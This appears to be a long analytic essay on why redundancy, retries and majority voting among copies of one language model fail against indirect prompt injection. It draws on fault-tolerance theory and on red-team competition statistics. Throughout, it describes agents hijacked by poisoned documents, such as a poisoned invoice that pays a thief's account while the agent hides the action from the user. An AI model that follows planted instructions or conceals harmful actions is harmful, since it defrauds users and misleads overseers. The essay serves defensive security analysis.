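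The modified version keeps shared records for real breakdowns, so it should recover from them about as well as the original. With four tenants, however, only 13 of 40 requests succeeded immediately after a breakdown ended, compared with 35 of 40 for the original, and Gao and colleagues do not know why.

Most of the tests used simulated models, and all the 64-tenant tests ran on a single computer. The attack based on refused requests requires the attacker to know a deployment's internal identifier, and Gao and colleagues did not measure how hard that is to find. They got a similar effect on a second gateway, Kong, with an optional health-checking feature switched on. The basic finding seems solid because it follows from the design of the records, but it is unknown how often tenants disturb each other this way in real services.

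Much larger systems have the same kind of hidden connection. In October 2026, a Google data centre in Britain lost power, which took down one of the three zones in its region. Google Cloud (2026) reports that customers in the other two zones had trouble too. Software moved its work out of the failed zone all at once and filled up the spare capacity in the other two, and some services that were supposed to survive the loss of a zone turned out to depend on components inside it. Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2026) describes an incident in Oregon two months earlier that began with planned work on a fibre-optic line. The network between data centres became congested, a metadata service that many products rely on slowed down, and more than 20 of those products had errors or delays for over two hours.

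Brooker's *Some risks of coordinating only sometimes* explains why such connections stay hidden. Single machines in a large service fail all the time, so engineers constantly see how the system handles it. Large groups of machines seldom fail together, and when they do, a central controller may suddenly face thousands of times its usual traffic, a scale nobody has tested. Brooker describes an approach at AWS that strictly limits how much the parts of a system can communicate with each other, even during a failure. Gao and colleagues' separate records follow the same idea, and both approaches give up some useful coordination for this protection.

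### No shared code or data fails everywhere

On 12 June 2025, about 70 Google Cloud products and ten Google office products, including Gmail, began returning errors around the world. Google (2025) traced the cause to a faulty automatic update to the system that checks each incoming API request against quotas and policies before letting it through. Google's engineers got most regions working again within two hours by bypassing the check, and the incident lasted three hours in total.

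Google's engineers had introduced a new policy feature one region at a time, according to the company's full report (quoted in Willison, 2025). But the faulty part of the code ran only when a certain kind of policy appeared, and none appeared during the rollout, so the bug reached every region without causing any visible problems.

At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy with blank fields entered Google's databases, which copied it to all regions within seconds because Google needs the same quotas everywhere. The checking program in each region read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again. The code had no feature flag, a switch for turning on new code gradually. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* quotes Google's explanation that a flag would have exposed the problem in testing.

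AWS's eight workers also shared a bug, but sharding limited the request that triggered it to two of them. In Google's outage, the trigger was data that no customer had sent and that the system itself delivered to every region. The premise can hold even if all the workers have the same flaw, as long as the trigger reaches only a few of them. Copies of one model share their flaws, but whether the same trigger reaches them all depends on their inputs.

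The recovery also supported Brooker's point about controllers. Google reports that the policy database in one American region became overloaded, and that region took about an hour longer to recover than the others.

In a smaller incident in February 2026, a configuration change caused certain requests to overload the safety filter that supports all of Google's Gemini models. Customers in American regions and on Google's global address got errors for almost two hours. According to Google Cloud's report, the problem affected every Gemini model on its Vertex AI service, from the 2.0 generation to previews of 3.0. An operator that had spread its tenants over several of these models would have had trouble with all of them, because they shared the filter.

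Backup equipment can also share a flaw. The British data centre that lost power in October 2026 had two incoming supplies and a bank of diesel generators. Two controllers, one active and one on standby, were meant to start the generators. Engineers had disconnected one supply for repairs when a cable fault cut off the other. Both controllers ran identical logic and read the same sensors, which still detected voltage on the disconnected line. Neither started the generators, and the batteries ran out within minutes. The standby would have helped if the active controller had broken down, but it gave no protection against a mistake in the logic because it had the same mistake and received the same misleading reading.

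### Random shards when the workers themselves fail

If a power cut takes down enough workers at once, it may take down every worker assigned to some tenant. *Copysets* (Cidon, Rumble and colleagues, 2013) analyzes how random assignment affects this risk in data storage.

Large storage systems cut data into chunks and keep three copies of each chunk on different machines. A chunk is like a tenant with three workers, because it is lost only if all three machines are. Many systems choose the machines at random, which works well when machines break one at a time. But once or twice a year a whole data centre loses power, and 0.5 to 1 percent of its machines do not restart when the power returns.

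If 1 percent of machines fail, the chance that they include all three holding a given chunk is about one in a million. But a cluster holds millions of chunks, and with random placement almost every new chunk adds another combination of three machines whose joint failure would lose data. Cidon and colleagues calculated that a cluster of 5,000 machines running RAMCloud, a storage system from Stanford, would lose some data in 99.99 percent of such outages. If the operator instead divided the machines into fixed groups of three and kept all three copies of each chunk within one group, the cluster would lose data in 0.15 percent of them.

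The fixed groups do not save any data on average. Each chunk still depends on three machines, and its chance of losing all three is the same whether or not thousands of other chunks depend on the same three. What changes is how the losses clump together. By Cidon and colleagues' estimates, with one outage a year, random placement would lose about 344 megabytes every time, while fixed groups would lose 64 gigabytes about once in 625 years. (These two figures do not quite agree with the principle, since 64 gigabytes in 625 years comes to about 100 megabytes a year. The gap is roughly a factor of three, so one figure may count the three copies differently from the other.)

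The same calculation applies to a million tenants, each assigned five of 100 workers, when some number of workers fail at random. Fixed sharding divides the workers into 20 groups of five, each serving 50,000 tenants, while shuffle sharding picks five workers at random for each tenant. The table shows the average number of tenants that lose all five workers, which is the same for both designs, and the probability that at least one tenant does.

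| Workers down, out of 100 | Average number of tenants cut off | Chance that anyone is cut off, shuffle shards | Chance that anyone is cut off, fixed shards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 96% | 0.007% |
| 20 | 206 | over 99.9% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 28,000 | over 99.9% | 46% |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% |

When ten random workers fail, shuffle sharding nearly always cuts off a few tenants. Fixed sharding almost always cuts off none, but about once in 15,000 such failures it cuts off 50,000 tenants at once. An individual tenant's risk is about three in a million under either design, so it has no reason to prefer one over the other.

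Shuffle sharding did much better in the earlier examples because a poison request takes down exactly the workers of one tenant, rather than random workers. With fixed shards, 49,999 other tenants depend on the same five workers and go down too, while with shuffle shards, an average of about 0.01 other tenants have the same five workers. This advantage disappears if the failure is unrelated to which tenants share a shard.

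Operators disagree about whether rare, large losses are better than frequent, small ones. An engineer at Facebook told Cidon and colleagues that he preferred rare, large losses, because losing even one block of data creates a large, fixed amount of work for the staff who must locate and restore it. A manager at LinkedIn similarly said that an application often has to recompute its whole data set if any part is missing. Luiz André Barroso of Google thought that other providers might prefer frequent, small losses, which put less sudden strain on their machines and networks. Small losses may also be better when the losses are outages for tenants, since a company can apologise to three customers and help each of them, whereas an outage for 50,000 is a public event. But if the service must investigate and report every time a customer goes down, losing a few customers in nearly every incident could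 be more expensive.

With fixed groups of three, restoring a failed machine's data is slow because only two other machines hold copies. Cidon and colleagues also designed a compromise that shuffles the list of machines several times and cuts each shuffled list into groups of three. Each machine then belongs to several groups, which usually have no other machine in common, and all copies of a chunk must stay within one group. In an example with nine machines, random placement leaves 54 of the 84 possible trios each holding every copy of some chunk, so if three machines fail, the chance of losing data is 64 percent. The compromise reduces this to six trios and 7 percent, and each machine still shares its data with four others. For a cluster like Facebook's, it reduced the chance of data loss in an outage from 22.8 to 0.78 percent.

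An operator could limit the number of different shuffle shards in the same way. Random worker failures would then cause fewer incidents, but each poison request would take down more tenants, because more of them would have identical shards. The average number of tenants that random failures cut off is the same either way, and if all 100 workers fail together, how the operator assigned them makes no difference.

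## Why retries and voting do not catch a hijacked agent

Shuffle sharding also relies on failures being visible. A tenant's software moves to its next worker only when it gets an error or no answer. A hijacked agent keeps running but serves an attacker's purpose. It returns an ordinary reply, so the tenant's software accepts it.

### Failures that stop and failures that keep answering

Computer scientists have distinguished these two kinds of failure since the early 1980s. Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, described a processor that halts automatically after any internal failure, before the effects become visible. Schneider (1984), in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, listed three properties that a fail-stop processor needs:

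1. It halts instead of making an erroneous change that other processors could see.
2. Any other processor can detect that it has halted.
3. Part of its storage survives the failure, and other processors can read it and take over the work.

Schneider admitted that most real processors do not even approximate this well. Many systems replace the second property with a timeout and treat a machine as halted if it has not answered within a set time. Shuffle sharding does the same when a tenant's software gives up on a worker that does not respond.

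A component with a Byzantine failure keeps running and can do anything, including sending wrong answers or different answers to different parts of the system. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), in which Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagined generals who must agree on a battle plan by messenger, although some of them are traitors. They noted that engineers often avoid the expense of handling such failures by assuming that a computer may fail to respond but will never respond incorrectly. They also considered a case close to that of a hijacked agent, in which the faulty machine is "a perfectly good processor" controlled by someone trying to disrupt the system.

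The worker that runs a hijacked agent is also perfectly good, so there is no internal failure to make it halt.

### A retry needs an error

In AWS's example, the customer called rose has workers one and eight. Suppose rose's agent on worker one reads a poisoned invoice, pays the wrong account and reports that it has paid the bill. Rose's software receives a successful answer, so it never contacts worker eight.

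*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents through material the agents read. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attempt counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. Success rates for the 13 models ranged from 0.5 percent (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5 percent (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Real attackers would probably succeed less often, because the competitors could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But when an agent hides a hijack, the tenant's software gets no sign of failure that would trigger a retry.

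Restarting the agent may not help either. In Anthropic's managed agents, a new harness resumes a crashed session from the last event in its log, an example of Schneider's third property. But if a document hijacked the agent, the log probably contains that document, and the new harness would continue the hijacked session.

Retries can even help the attacker. Suppose a safety check detects a problem and ends the task with an error. If the tenant's software treats this like any other error, it sends the task to the next worker, where another agent reads the same document and the attacker gets another chance.

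### Lost service and wrongful actions

Suppose that each of a tenant's k workers fails with probability p, independently of the others. The tenant loses service only if all of them fail, which has probability

p^k

A wrongful action, such as a payment to a thief, needs only one hijacked agent. If the attacker can try all k workers, the attack fails only if every agent resists it, which has probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one wrongful action is therefore

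1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1 and four workers, the chance of losing service is 0.0001, while the chance of a wrongful action is 0.34.

| Workers the attacker can try | Chance that all fail | Chance that at least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 0.00000001 | 0.57 |

Extra workers make the tenant more likely to get an answer (availability), but they can also make the answers and actions less likely to be right (integrity).

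The damage to integrity depends on the attacker getting several tries. If a task goes to one worker and ends there, the chance of a wrongful action is p, no matter how many other workers the tenant has. The attacker gets more tries if the software retries after a blocked attack, if several agents read the same page, or if the attacker is a user who can simply ask again. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout their competition. At 0.5 percent per attempt, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 139 attempts, if the attempts were independent. (A small number of skilled competitors had a disproportionate influence on the results, so a typical attacker might need many more.)

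Both formulas assume that workers fail independently. Suppose instead that one poisoned document in ten hijacks every copy of the model that reads it, and the other nine hijack none. The average p is still 0.1, but the chance that all four workers fail is now 0.1, and so is the chance that at least one fails. When failures are perfectly correlated, adding workers doesn't lower the chance that all of them fail or raise the chance that at least one does.

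### Comparing the answers of several agents

An obvious way to guard against one agent's wrong answer is to give several agents the same task and act only on what most of them propose. Lamport and colleagues wrote that this was the only way they knew to build a reliable computer, apart from using intrinsically reliable components.

The number of replicas (copies doing the same job) a service needs depends on how they fail. *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (Schneider, 1990) gives the number needed to survive f failures. If failed replicas halt, f + 1 are enough, because at least one will still be working and will answer correctly. If failed replicas can give wrong answers, the service needs 2f + 1, so that correct answers are still in the majority. Both numbers assume that every replica receives the same request.

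Ensuring that every participant receives the same message is harder when the sender may be faulty. Lamport and colleagues proved that tolerating f faulty participants takes at least 3f + 1 participants in total if they can exchange only ordinary, unsigned messages. Suppose there are a commander and two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. The commander orders the first lieutenant to attack, but the second lieutenant says he was ordered to retreat. The first lieutenant can't tell whether the second is lying or the commander sent two different orders, because he receives the same messages in both cases. He must obey the commander, who may be loyal. The second lieutenant must obey for the same reason, so a traitorous commander can make one attack and the other retreat.

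With a fourth general, each lieutenant can take the majority of three reports, and one traitor can no longer make the loyal lieutenants disagree. Three generals cannot cope with one traitor, so 3f generals cannot cope with f traitors. If they could, three generals could each simulate f of them and cope with one traitor. This limit does not apply if the generals can sign their messages in a way that traitors cannot forge.

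All of these counts allow for some, but not all, of the replicas being faulty. Schneider's tutorial assumes that each failure affects at most one processor, which is reasonable when the processors are physically and electrically separate. But that separation does not prevent a document that every replica reads from hijacking all of them.

Seven replicas can tolerate two Byzantine failures. If each fails independently with probability 0.1, the chance that three or more fail is about 2.6 percent. With 13 replicas, which can tolerate four failures, the chance of exceeding the limit falls to 0.6 percent. But if one poisoned document in ten hijacks every copy, the chance of exceeding the limit is 10 percent whether there are seven replicas, 13 or a thousand. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that the standard theory assumes a fixed, known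 number of faulty participants, but the number of compromised agents can grow as an attack spreads.

Voting also works against sharding, because every replica has to process the same input. If a tenant's four workers vote on each task, a poisoned document reaches four agents instead of one. Lamport and colleagues noted that their method could only ensure that all the processors used the same input, and could not make a meaningless input meaningful. For important inputs, they recommended several separate sources, such as redundant radars in a missile defence system. An agent could similarly check a supplier's bank details against a record that the sender of the invoice cannot change.

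### How sampling affects the vote

Random sampling makes separate runs on the same input x roughly independent, and each run fails with probability θ(x). Suppose five agents vote and the hijacked ones all propose the action the attacker wants.

| θ(x), chance of hijacking one agent | Chance of hijacking a majority of five |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.009 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 |

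Majority voting makes an attack more likely to succeed if it works more than half the time on a single instance, and less likely if it works less often than that. Inputs that work more than half the time seem to exist. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, at least half succeeded again for the Claude and GPT families. That is an average, so it could include some attacks that nearly always work and others that succeeded mostly by luck.

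A stricter rule is to act only if all the agents agree. Schneider's 1984 design used this rule to make ordinary processors behave like a single fail-stop processor: k + 1 processors run the same program, and the system halts them if their outputs differ. With five agents and θ(x) = 0.5, the system would take the wrongful action about 3 percent of the time, and about 94 percent of the time the agents would disagree and the task would stop. Stopping the task turns the hijack into a visible failure, which shuffle sharding needs.

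The drawback is that harmless differences between agents can also stop a task. If the tenant's software retries after each stop, the attacker gets another 3 percent chance each time, or about 12 percent over four rounds. Schneider's design provides no guarantee if every copy fails, because identical wrong outputs pass the comparison.

### When every copy agrees

In *Scaling sameness*, the Gradient Institute writes that "systemic failure presents as successful corroboration." The operator sees that several agents have checked the work and agree, and that none has reported a problem. The Institute therefore recommends treating unanimous agreement as a possible warning sign, especially in ambiguous or unfamiliar situations.

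The usual case for trusting a majority is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter is right more than half the time and errs independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) models what happens when a hidden common cause, such as shared training, makes many agents likely to give the same wrong answer. When that cause is present, the wrong answer can win the vote even though some agents have found the right one, and adding agents of the same kind mostly adds votes for the wrong answer.

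In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) sampled eight answers from one small model, Qwen3-8B, to each question in the medical set MedQA. All eight answers agreed on 746 questions, 59 percent of the total, and 100 of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79 percent of the unanimous answers were wrong. No measure of agreement could separate the right unanimous answers from the wrong ones, because all eight samples agreed in both cases.

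Wang, Wang and Yang had more success when they searched for evidence against the unanimous answer and asked the model again. The model changed 14 to 26.5 percent of its wrong answers, compared with 3.3 to 5.5 percent of its right ones. The difference is useful, though most wrong answers did not change.

Correlation also reduces how much each extra opinion is worth. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language models used as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. They estimate that the ten together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The standard formula for n equally correlated measurements gives the same result:

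n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. These judges were different models, and copies of a single model may well share more errors.

Neither experiment involved an attacker. The model happened to be consistently wrong on the medical questions, whereas an attacker can search for inputs that mislead every copy.

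### Hijacks that leave a trace

Comparing runs still catches random errors. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes majority voting among 2f + 1 agents to catch errors it assumes are "incorrect but not adversarial". If an agent misreads a date in one run out of ten because of random sampling alone, a majority of five runs will make the same mistake in fewer than one task out of a hundred. An operator could reasonably pay for voting even if it gave no protection against attacks.

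Groups of agents can also do better than the classical limit suggests. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) tested groups of seven agents on school-level mathematics problems and found that most arrangements could maintain consensus with as many as six malicious members. This is consistent with the proof by Lamport and colleagues, because a lieutenant can learn the order only through messages, whereas an agent can solve the problem itself and ignore the others. The experiment made particular agents malicious and left the rest alone, so it did not test a cause that affects them all.

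*Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) found much less resilience when agents had to agree on a number and had no preference about which one. A single malicious agent was enough to make consensus collapse. In most of these failures, the agents reached no decision rather than a corrupted one, so the group lost availability more than integrity.

Another kind of comparison works even if all the copies share a weakness, because it gives them different inputs. *APEX* (2026) describes a defence called MELON, which runs an agent a second time on the same retrieved material but replaces the user's task with a neutral prompt. MELON flags any tool call that appears in both runs, since only the retrieved material could have prompted it in the second. Identical weights help here, because an instruction that hijacks the first run is likely to hijack the second. But *APEX* also explains why the source of an action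 does not show whether the user authorised it. An agent told to pay Alice may have to look up her account number, so a legitimate payment can also depend on retrieved material.

Some hijacks are visible without any comparison. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, only about a quarter to a half of the harmful actions, depending on the model, came with a final reply that passed all the checks. The checks always included whether the reply hid the attack, so an attentive user might have noticed many of the other hijacks, although possibly after the damage was done. Most agent products also log tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

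Software can watch for simpler signs, such as a tool refusing a call. If a hijacked agent in AWS's clinic assistant tried to open another user's memory records, its temporary credentials would not work. The operator could then treat the refused call as an alarm instead of an error to retry.

Software outside the model can also check what the agent sends out. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences against an automated attacker that learned from its failures in more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. Only a filter in ordinary application code held. It checked each response before the user received it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This kind of filter works best when the operator knows in advance what must not get out. It would have more trouble with rose's invoice,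 where the payment looks normal except that the account belongs to someone else.

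## Why copies of one model fail on the same input

Voting and retries work best when workers fail on different inputs. Engineers in the 1970s hoped to achieve this in ordinary software through N-version programming. Several programmers write the same program separately, a computer runs every version on each input, and the majority answer wins, so the other versions can outvote one programmer's mistake. In the 1980s, researchers tested whether the versions really failed on different inputs, and the mathematics they developed also applies to copies of a language model.

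### Harder and easier inputs

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) describes a large hypothetical population of programmers who each write a program to the same specification. For any input x, θ(x) is the proportion of these programs that fail on x, which is also the chance that one picked at random fails.

Suppose that inputs arrive at random. A randomly picked program then fails with probability E[θ], the average of θ(x) over all inputs. Now pick two programs and give both the same input. Each fails with probability θ(x), and since the programmers worked separately, both fail on that particular input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

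P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Assuming independent failures would give only (E[θ])². The extra term, Var(θ), is the variance of θ(x) across inputs. It is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise. So when some inputs are harder than others, programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the programmers never communicated.

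Eckhardt and Lee gave the example of two similar coins that each come up tails 40 percent of the time under one condition and 60 percent under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin comes up tails half the time overall. If the results were independent, both coins would come up tails with probability 0.25. The actual probability is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26 because both coins face the same condition, even though neither affects the other.

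A low failure rate does not make failures independent either. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's calculations, every program handles about 99 percent of inputs correctly, and between 1 and 10 percent of programs fail on each of the rest. The average program then fails on only two inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would make failure more than 100,000 times rarer. In their model it becomes only about 100 times rarer, and getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs instead of five. (They made up the numbers for illustration, because nobody had measured θ for real programs.)

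The equation describes an average pair of programs. Two particular programs may, by chance, have flaws that affect entirely different inputs. This can't happen with copies of one model, because they all have the same weights and therefore the same flaws in those weights.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) directly tested this assumption. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked 28th program.

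Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 percent of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 127 tests. The actual number was 1,255, roughly ten times as many. In most of these tests two, three or four programs failed, but in two of them eight did.

The mistakes behind these failures show that the same flaw can cause quite different failures, depending on the code around it. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's rounded numbers. Each of their programs failed between 71 and 206 times because of this, but only eight tests caused more than one of them to fail. Other programmers forgot one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. One program failed 231 times because of this,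 and another failed 37 times, always on tests that the first also failed.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of N-version programming, and three of his former students disputed the result, arguing that the students who wrote the programs had followed a casual process with too little testing and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also pointed out that the study their critics relied on had counted identical faults in the code. The relevant measure was how often programs failed on the same input, which different faults can also cause.

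Their best argument was a later experiment led by NASA, with 20 programs and 921,000 inputs, whose results were also inconsistent with independent failures. It used a development method close to the one the critics favoured, and one of the critics took part.

N-version programming still reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. The average failure rate was 0.07 percent for a single program and about 0.004 percent for a group of three, though it would have been about 0.0001 percent for a group of three if the programs had failed independently. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they had tested.

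*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) says that such coincidences can arise because programmers who share training, a programming language or reference books tend to misread a problem in the same way. Copies of a language model share all of their training.

### The same average failure rate in three forms

The equation from the 1980s model also applies to copies of a language model, but the source of chance is different. In the 1980s model, it was the choice of programmer. With copies of a language model, the weights are fixed, and chance comes from the random sampling of tokens, the operator's system prompt, and whatever else is in an instance's context. For a poisoned input x, θ(x) is the share of runs in which the agent fails, averaged over all of these sources.

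Suppose the average failure rate is 1 percent. Here are three of the many ways that could come about:

- **Uniform:** every input hijacks an agent 1 percent of the time.
- **Coin-flip:** 2 percent of inputs work half the time, and the rest never work.
- **All-or-nothing:** 1 percent of inputs always work, and the rest never work.

The chance that four copies all fail on the same input is 0.01⁴ = 10⁻⁸ in the uniform case, 0.02 × 0.5⁴ = 0.00125 in the coin-flip case, and 0.01 × 1⁴ = 0.01 in the all-or-nothing case.

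| | Uniform | Coin-flip | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy fails | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| A second copy also fails, if the first did | 1% | 50% | 100% |
| All four copies fail | 0.000001% | 0.125% | 1% |
| At least one of four copies fails | 3.9% | 1.9% | 1% |
| Hijacked copies when 1,000 read the same input | About 10 every time | Usually none, but about 500 one time in 50 | Usually none, but all 1,000 one time in 100 |

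An operator who knows only the 1 percent average cannot tell the uniform case from the all-or-nothing case. An average of ten of the 1,000 copies are hijacked in both, but the uniform case regularly produces a few hijacked copies, while the all-or-nothing case usually produces none and occasionally produces 1,000.

The difference matters even more when an attacker chooses the inputs, which Eckhardt and Lee assumed arrive at random. If every input causes a failure 1 percent of the time, an attacker gains nothing by looking for a better one. In the other two cases, an attacker who finds a working input can send it repeatedly and raise the failure rate from 1 percent to 50 or 100 percent. The failure rate on the worst input an attacker can find is then a much better measure of the operator's risk than the average over all inputs.

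Sampling can also affect how often copies fail together. For a given average p, Var(θ) is largest, at p(1 − p), when every θ(x) is either 0 or 1. An operator who makes the server always pick the most likely token moves towards this extreme. Copies with the same weights and context would then nearly always do the same thing, apart from small differences caused by batching, so an operator who does this to get consistent answers may also get consistent failures.

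A tenant's agents usually share a system prompt as well as weights, so they are more alike than agents from different tenants. If an attack always works under half of all system prompts and never under the others, the chance that two agents both fail is 25 percent when their prompts are unrelated and 50 percent when they share a prompt.

### Success rates over repeated attempts

Some developers publish figures that bear on the real values of θ. They appear in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model and describe its abilities and risks. Testers try to hijack the model, and the card gives the share of targets on which they succeeded within one, ten, a hundred and so on attempts.

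If every attempt independently had the same chance p of success, the share of targets compromised within k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k, as for wrongful actions. If the chance varies between targets, the share is 1 − E[(1 − θ)^k], where θ is now the success rate against one target. When the average of θ is p, this share is never higher than the constant-rate prediction and is usually lower. A curve below that prediction therefore suggests that some targets are harder than others.

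Most of the public data is on Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for Opus 4.5 from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports figures for Opus 4.6 when the agent works through a graphical interface, with extended reasoning on and extra safeguards off. Schneier (2026) quotes figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. The last column below shows the values expected if the rate were constant.

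| Model | Within 1 attempt | Within more attempts | Prediction at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |

All the curves rise. If the testers sent the same text every time, this would show that sampling matters, because an attack that failed once later succeeded against the same weights. The longer curves also fall well short of the constant-rate prediction, so some targets held out against everything the testers tried. (The gap for Opus 5 is small enough that rounding could explain much of it.)

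A simple pattern fits all three numbers for Opus 4.5. Suppose each attempt has a 7.5 percent chance of succeeding against 63 percent of targets and no chance against the other 37 percent. Attacks would then succeed 4.7 percent of the time on one attempt, 34 percent within ten and 63 percent within a hundred. Other patterns could also fit, but this one shows how a low success rate on one attempt can grow into a high one over repeated attempts and then level off.

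However, these curves don't show whether θ(x) for a single text is closer to the uniform case or the all-or-nothing case. Suppose there are 1,000 attack texts aimed at one target. Each might work 7.5 percent of the time, or 75 might always work and the other 925 never. Either way, an attacker who picks a text at random for each attempt succeeds 7.5 percent of the time and gets the same rising curve. But if four copies all read the same randomly picked text, the chance that it hijacks all four is about 0.003 percent in the first case and 7.5 percent in the second.

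This ambiguity probably affects the published figures. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a benchmark that Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute built from a public competition. The benchmark has 4,700 attacks for 44 scenarios, or about 107 per scenario, so a hundred attempts on one scenario could easily be a hundred different texts.

### Attempts that all fail

In some tests, no attack succeeded. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts on Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, nobody hijacked Opus 5 in any of 129 browser scenarios. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which all 6,000 attempts to get secrets out of an email assistant failed. The assistant ran on Opus 4.6 and had protective rules in its prompt.

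When n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. The upper limit is 1.5 percent for the coding test and 0.05 percent for the email assistant. By the same rule, attempts in the browser test would succeed in fewer than about 2.3 percent of similar scenarios.

These limits apply only to attacks like the ones people tried. The 6,000 failures don't rule out some text that works every time but that nobody in the challenge thought of. Similarly, Willison thinks developers' training has made prompt injection much harder, but he still would not deploy a system where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

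### What two large competitions found

In the 2025 competition behind Gray Swan's benchmark, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break the rules of their deployments. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once on every kind of misbehaviour the organisers had chosen. The organisers then ran a selection of the successful attacks on 19 models. The models broke their rules in 20 to 60 percent of scenarios with one attempt per scenario, and most did so in nearly all scenarios with ten attempts.

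In the later competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported, some models did have a plateau. Attacks still succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scored scenarios, but against Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13. Roughly 60 of about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded. If all 37 scenarios had been equally hard, 60 successes scattered at random would have landed in about 30 of them. Its weaknesses therefore seem to be concentrated in certain situations, although the clustering may also reflect that competitors chose which scenarios to work on and could reuse attacks that had already worked.

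The model's steady success rate per attempt is compatible with a plateau because the two measure different things. Competitors kept finding new successes, perhaps mostly in scenarios where someone had already succeeded, while no one ever succeeded in other scenarios.

### Running the same attack again

The best evidence on individual texts is the organisers' rerun of 2,679 successful attacks, in which the repeat rate was at least half for the Claude and GPT families. This rate differs between the three cases above. The chance that an attack that has succeeded once will succeed again in the same situation is E[θ²] / E[θ]. If θ were the same for every text, as in the uniform case, this would equal the ordinary success rate, which for Opus 4.5 is 0.5 percent. A repeat rate of 50 percent is a hundred times higher. Most texts fail and those that work tend to work again, so real prompt injections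 look much more like the coin-flip case than the uniform one.

Rerunning each successful text once still leaves a wide range of possible failure rates for four copies. Suppose 0.5 percent of attempts make a copy fail, and exactly 50 percent of those successes repeat on a rerun. At one extreme, every text that ever works does so half the time, and four copies all fail on 0.005 × 0.5³ = 0.000625 of attempts, or one in 1,600. At the other extreme, half of the successes came from texts that always work and the other half from texts that almost never do. Four copies then all fail on about 0.005 × 0.5 = 0.0025 of attempts, or one in 400. If the copies failed independently, all four would fail on fewer than one in a billion attempts, so the independence formula underestimates the rate by a factor of about one million in the first case and four million in the second.

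These figures are rough. Dziemian and colleagues reran at most nine successful attacks for each model and scenario, which underweights scenarios with many successes. They reran each attack in the same scenario with the same earlier conversation, so the repeat rate describes copies with identical contexts. Agents from different tenants would probably agree less often.

The repeat rate was about as high for the strongest models as for weaker ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, against which attacks succeeded 17 times as often overall as against Opus 4.5. Safety training seems to have made working attacks much rarer but no less reliable.

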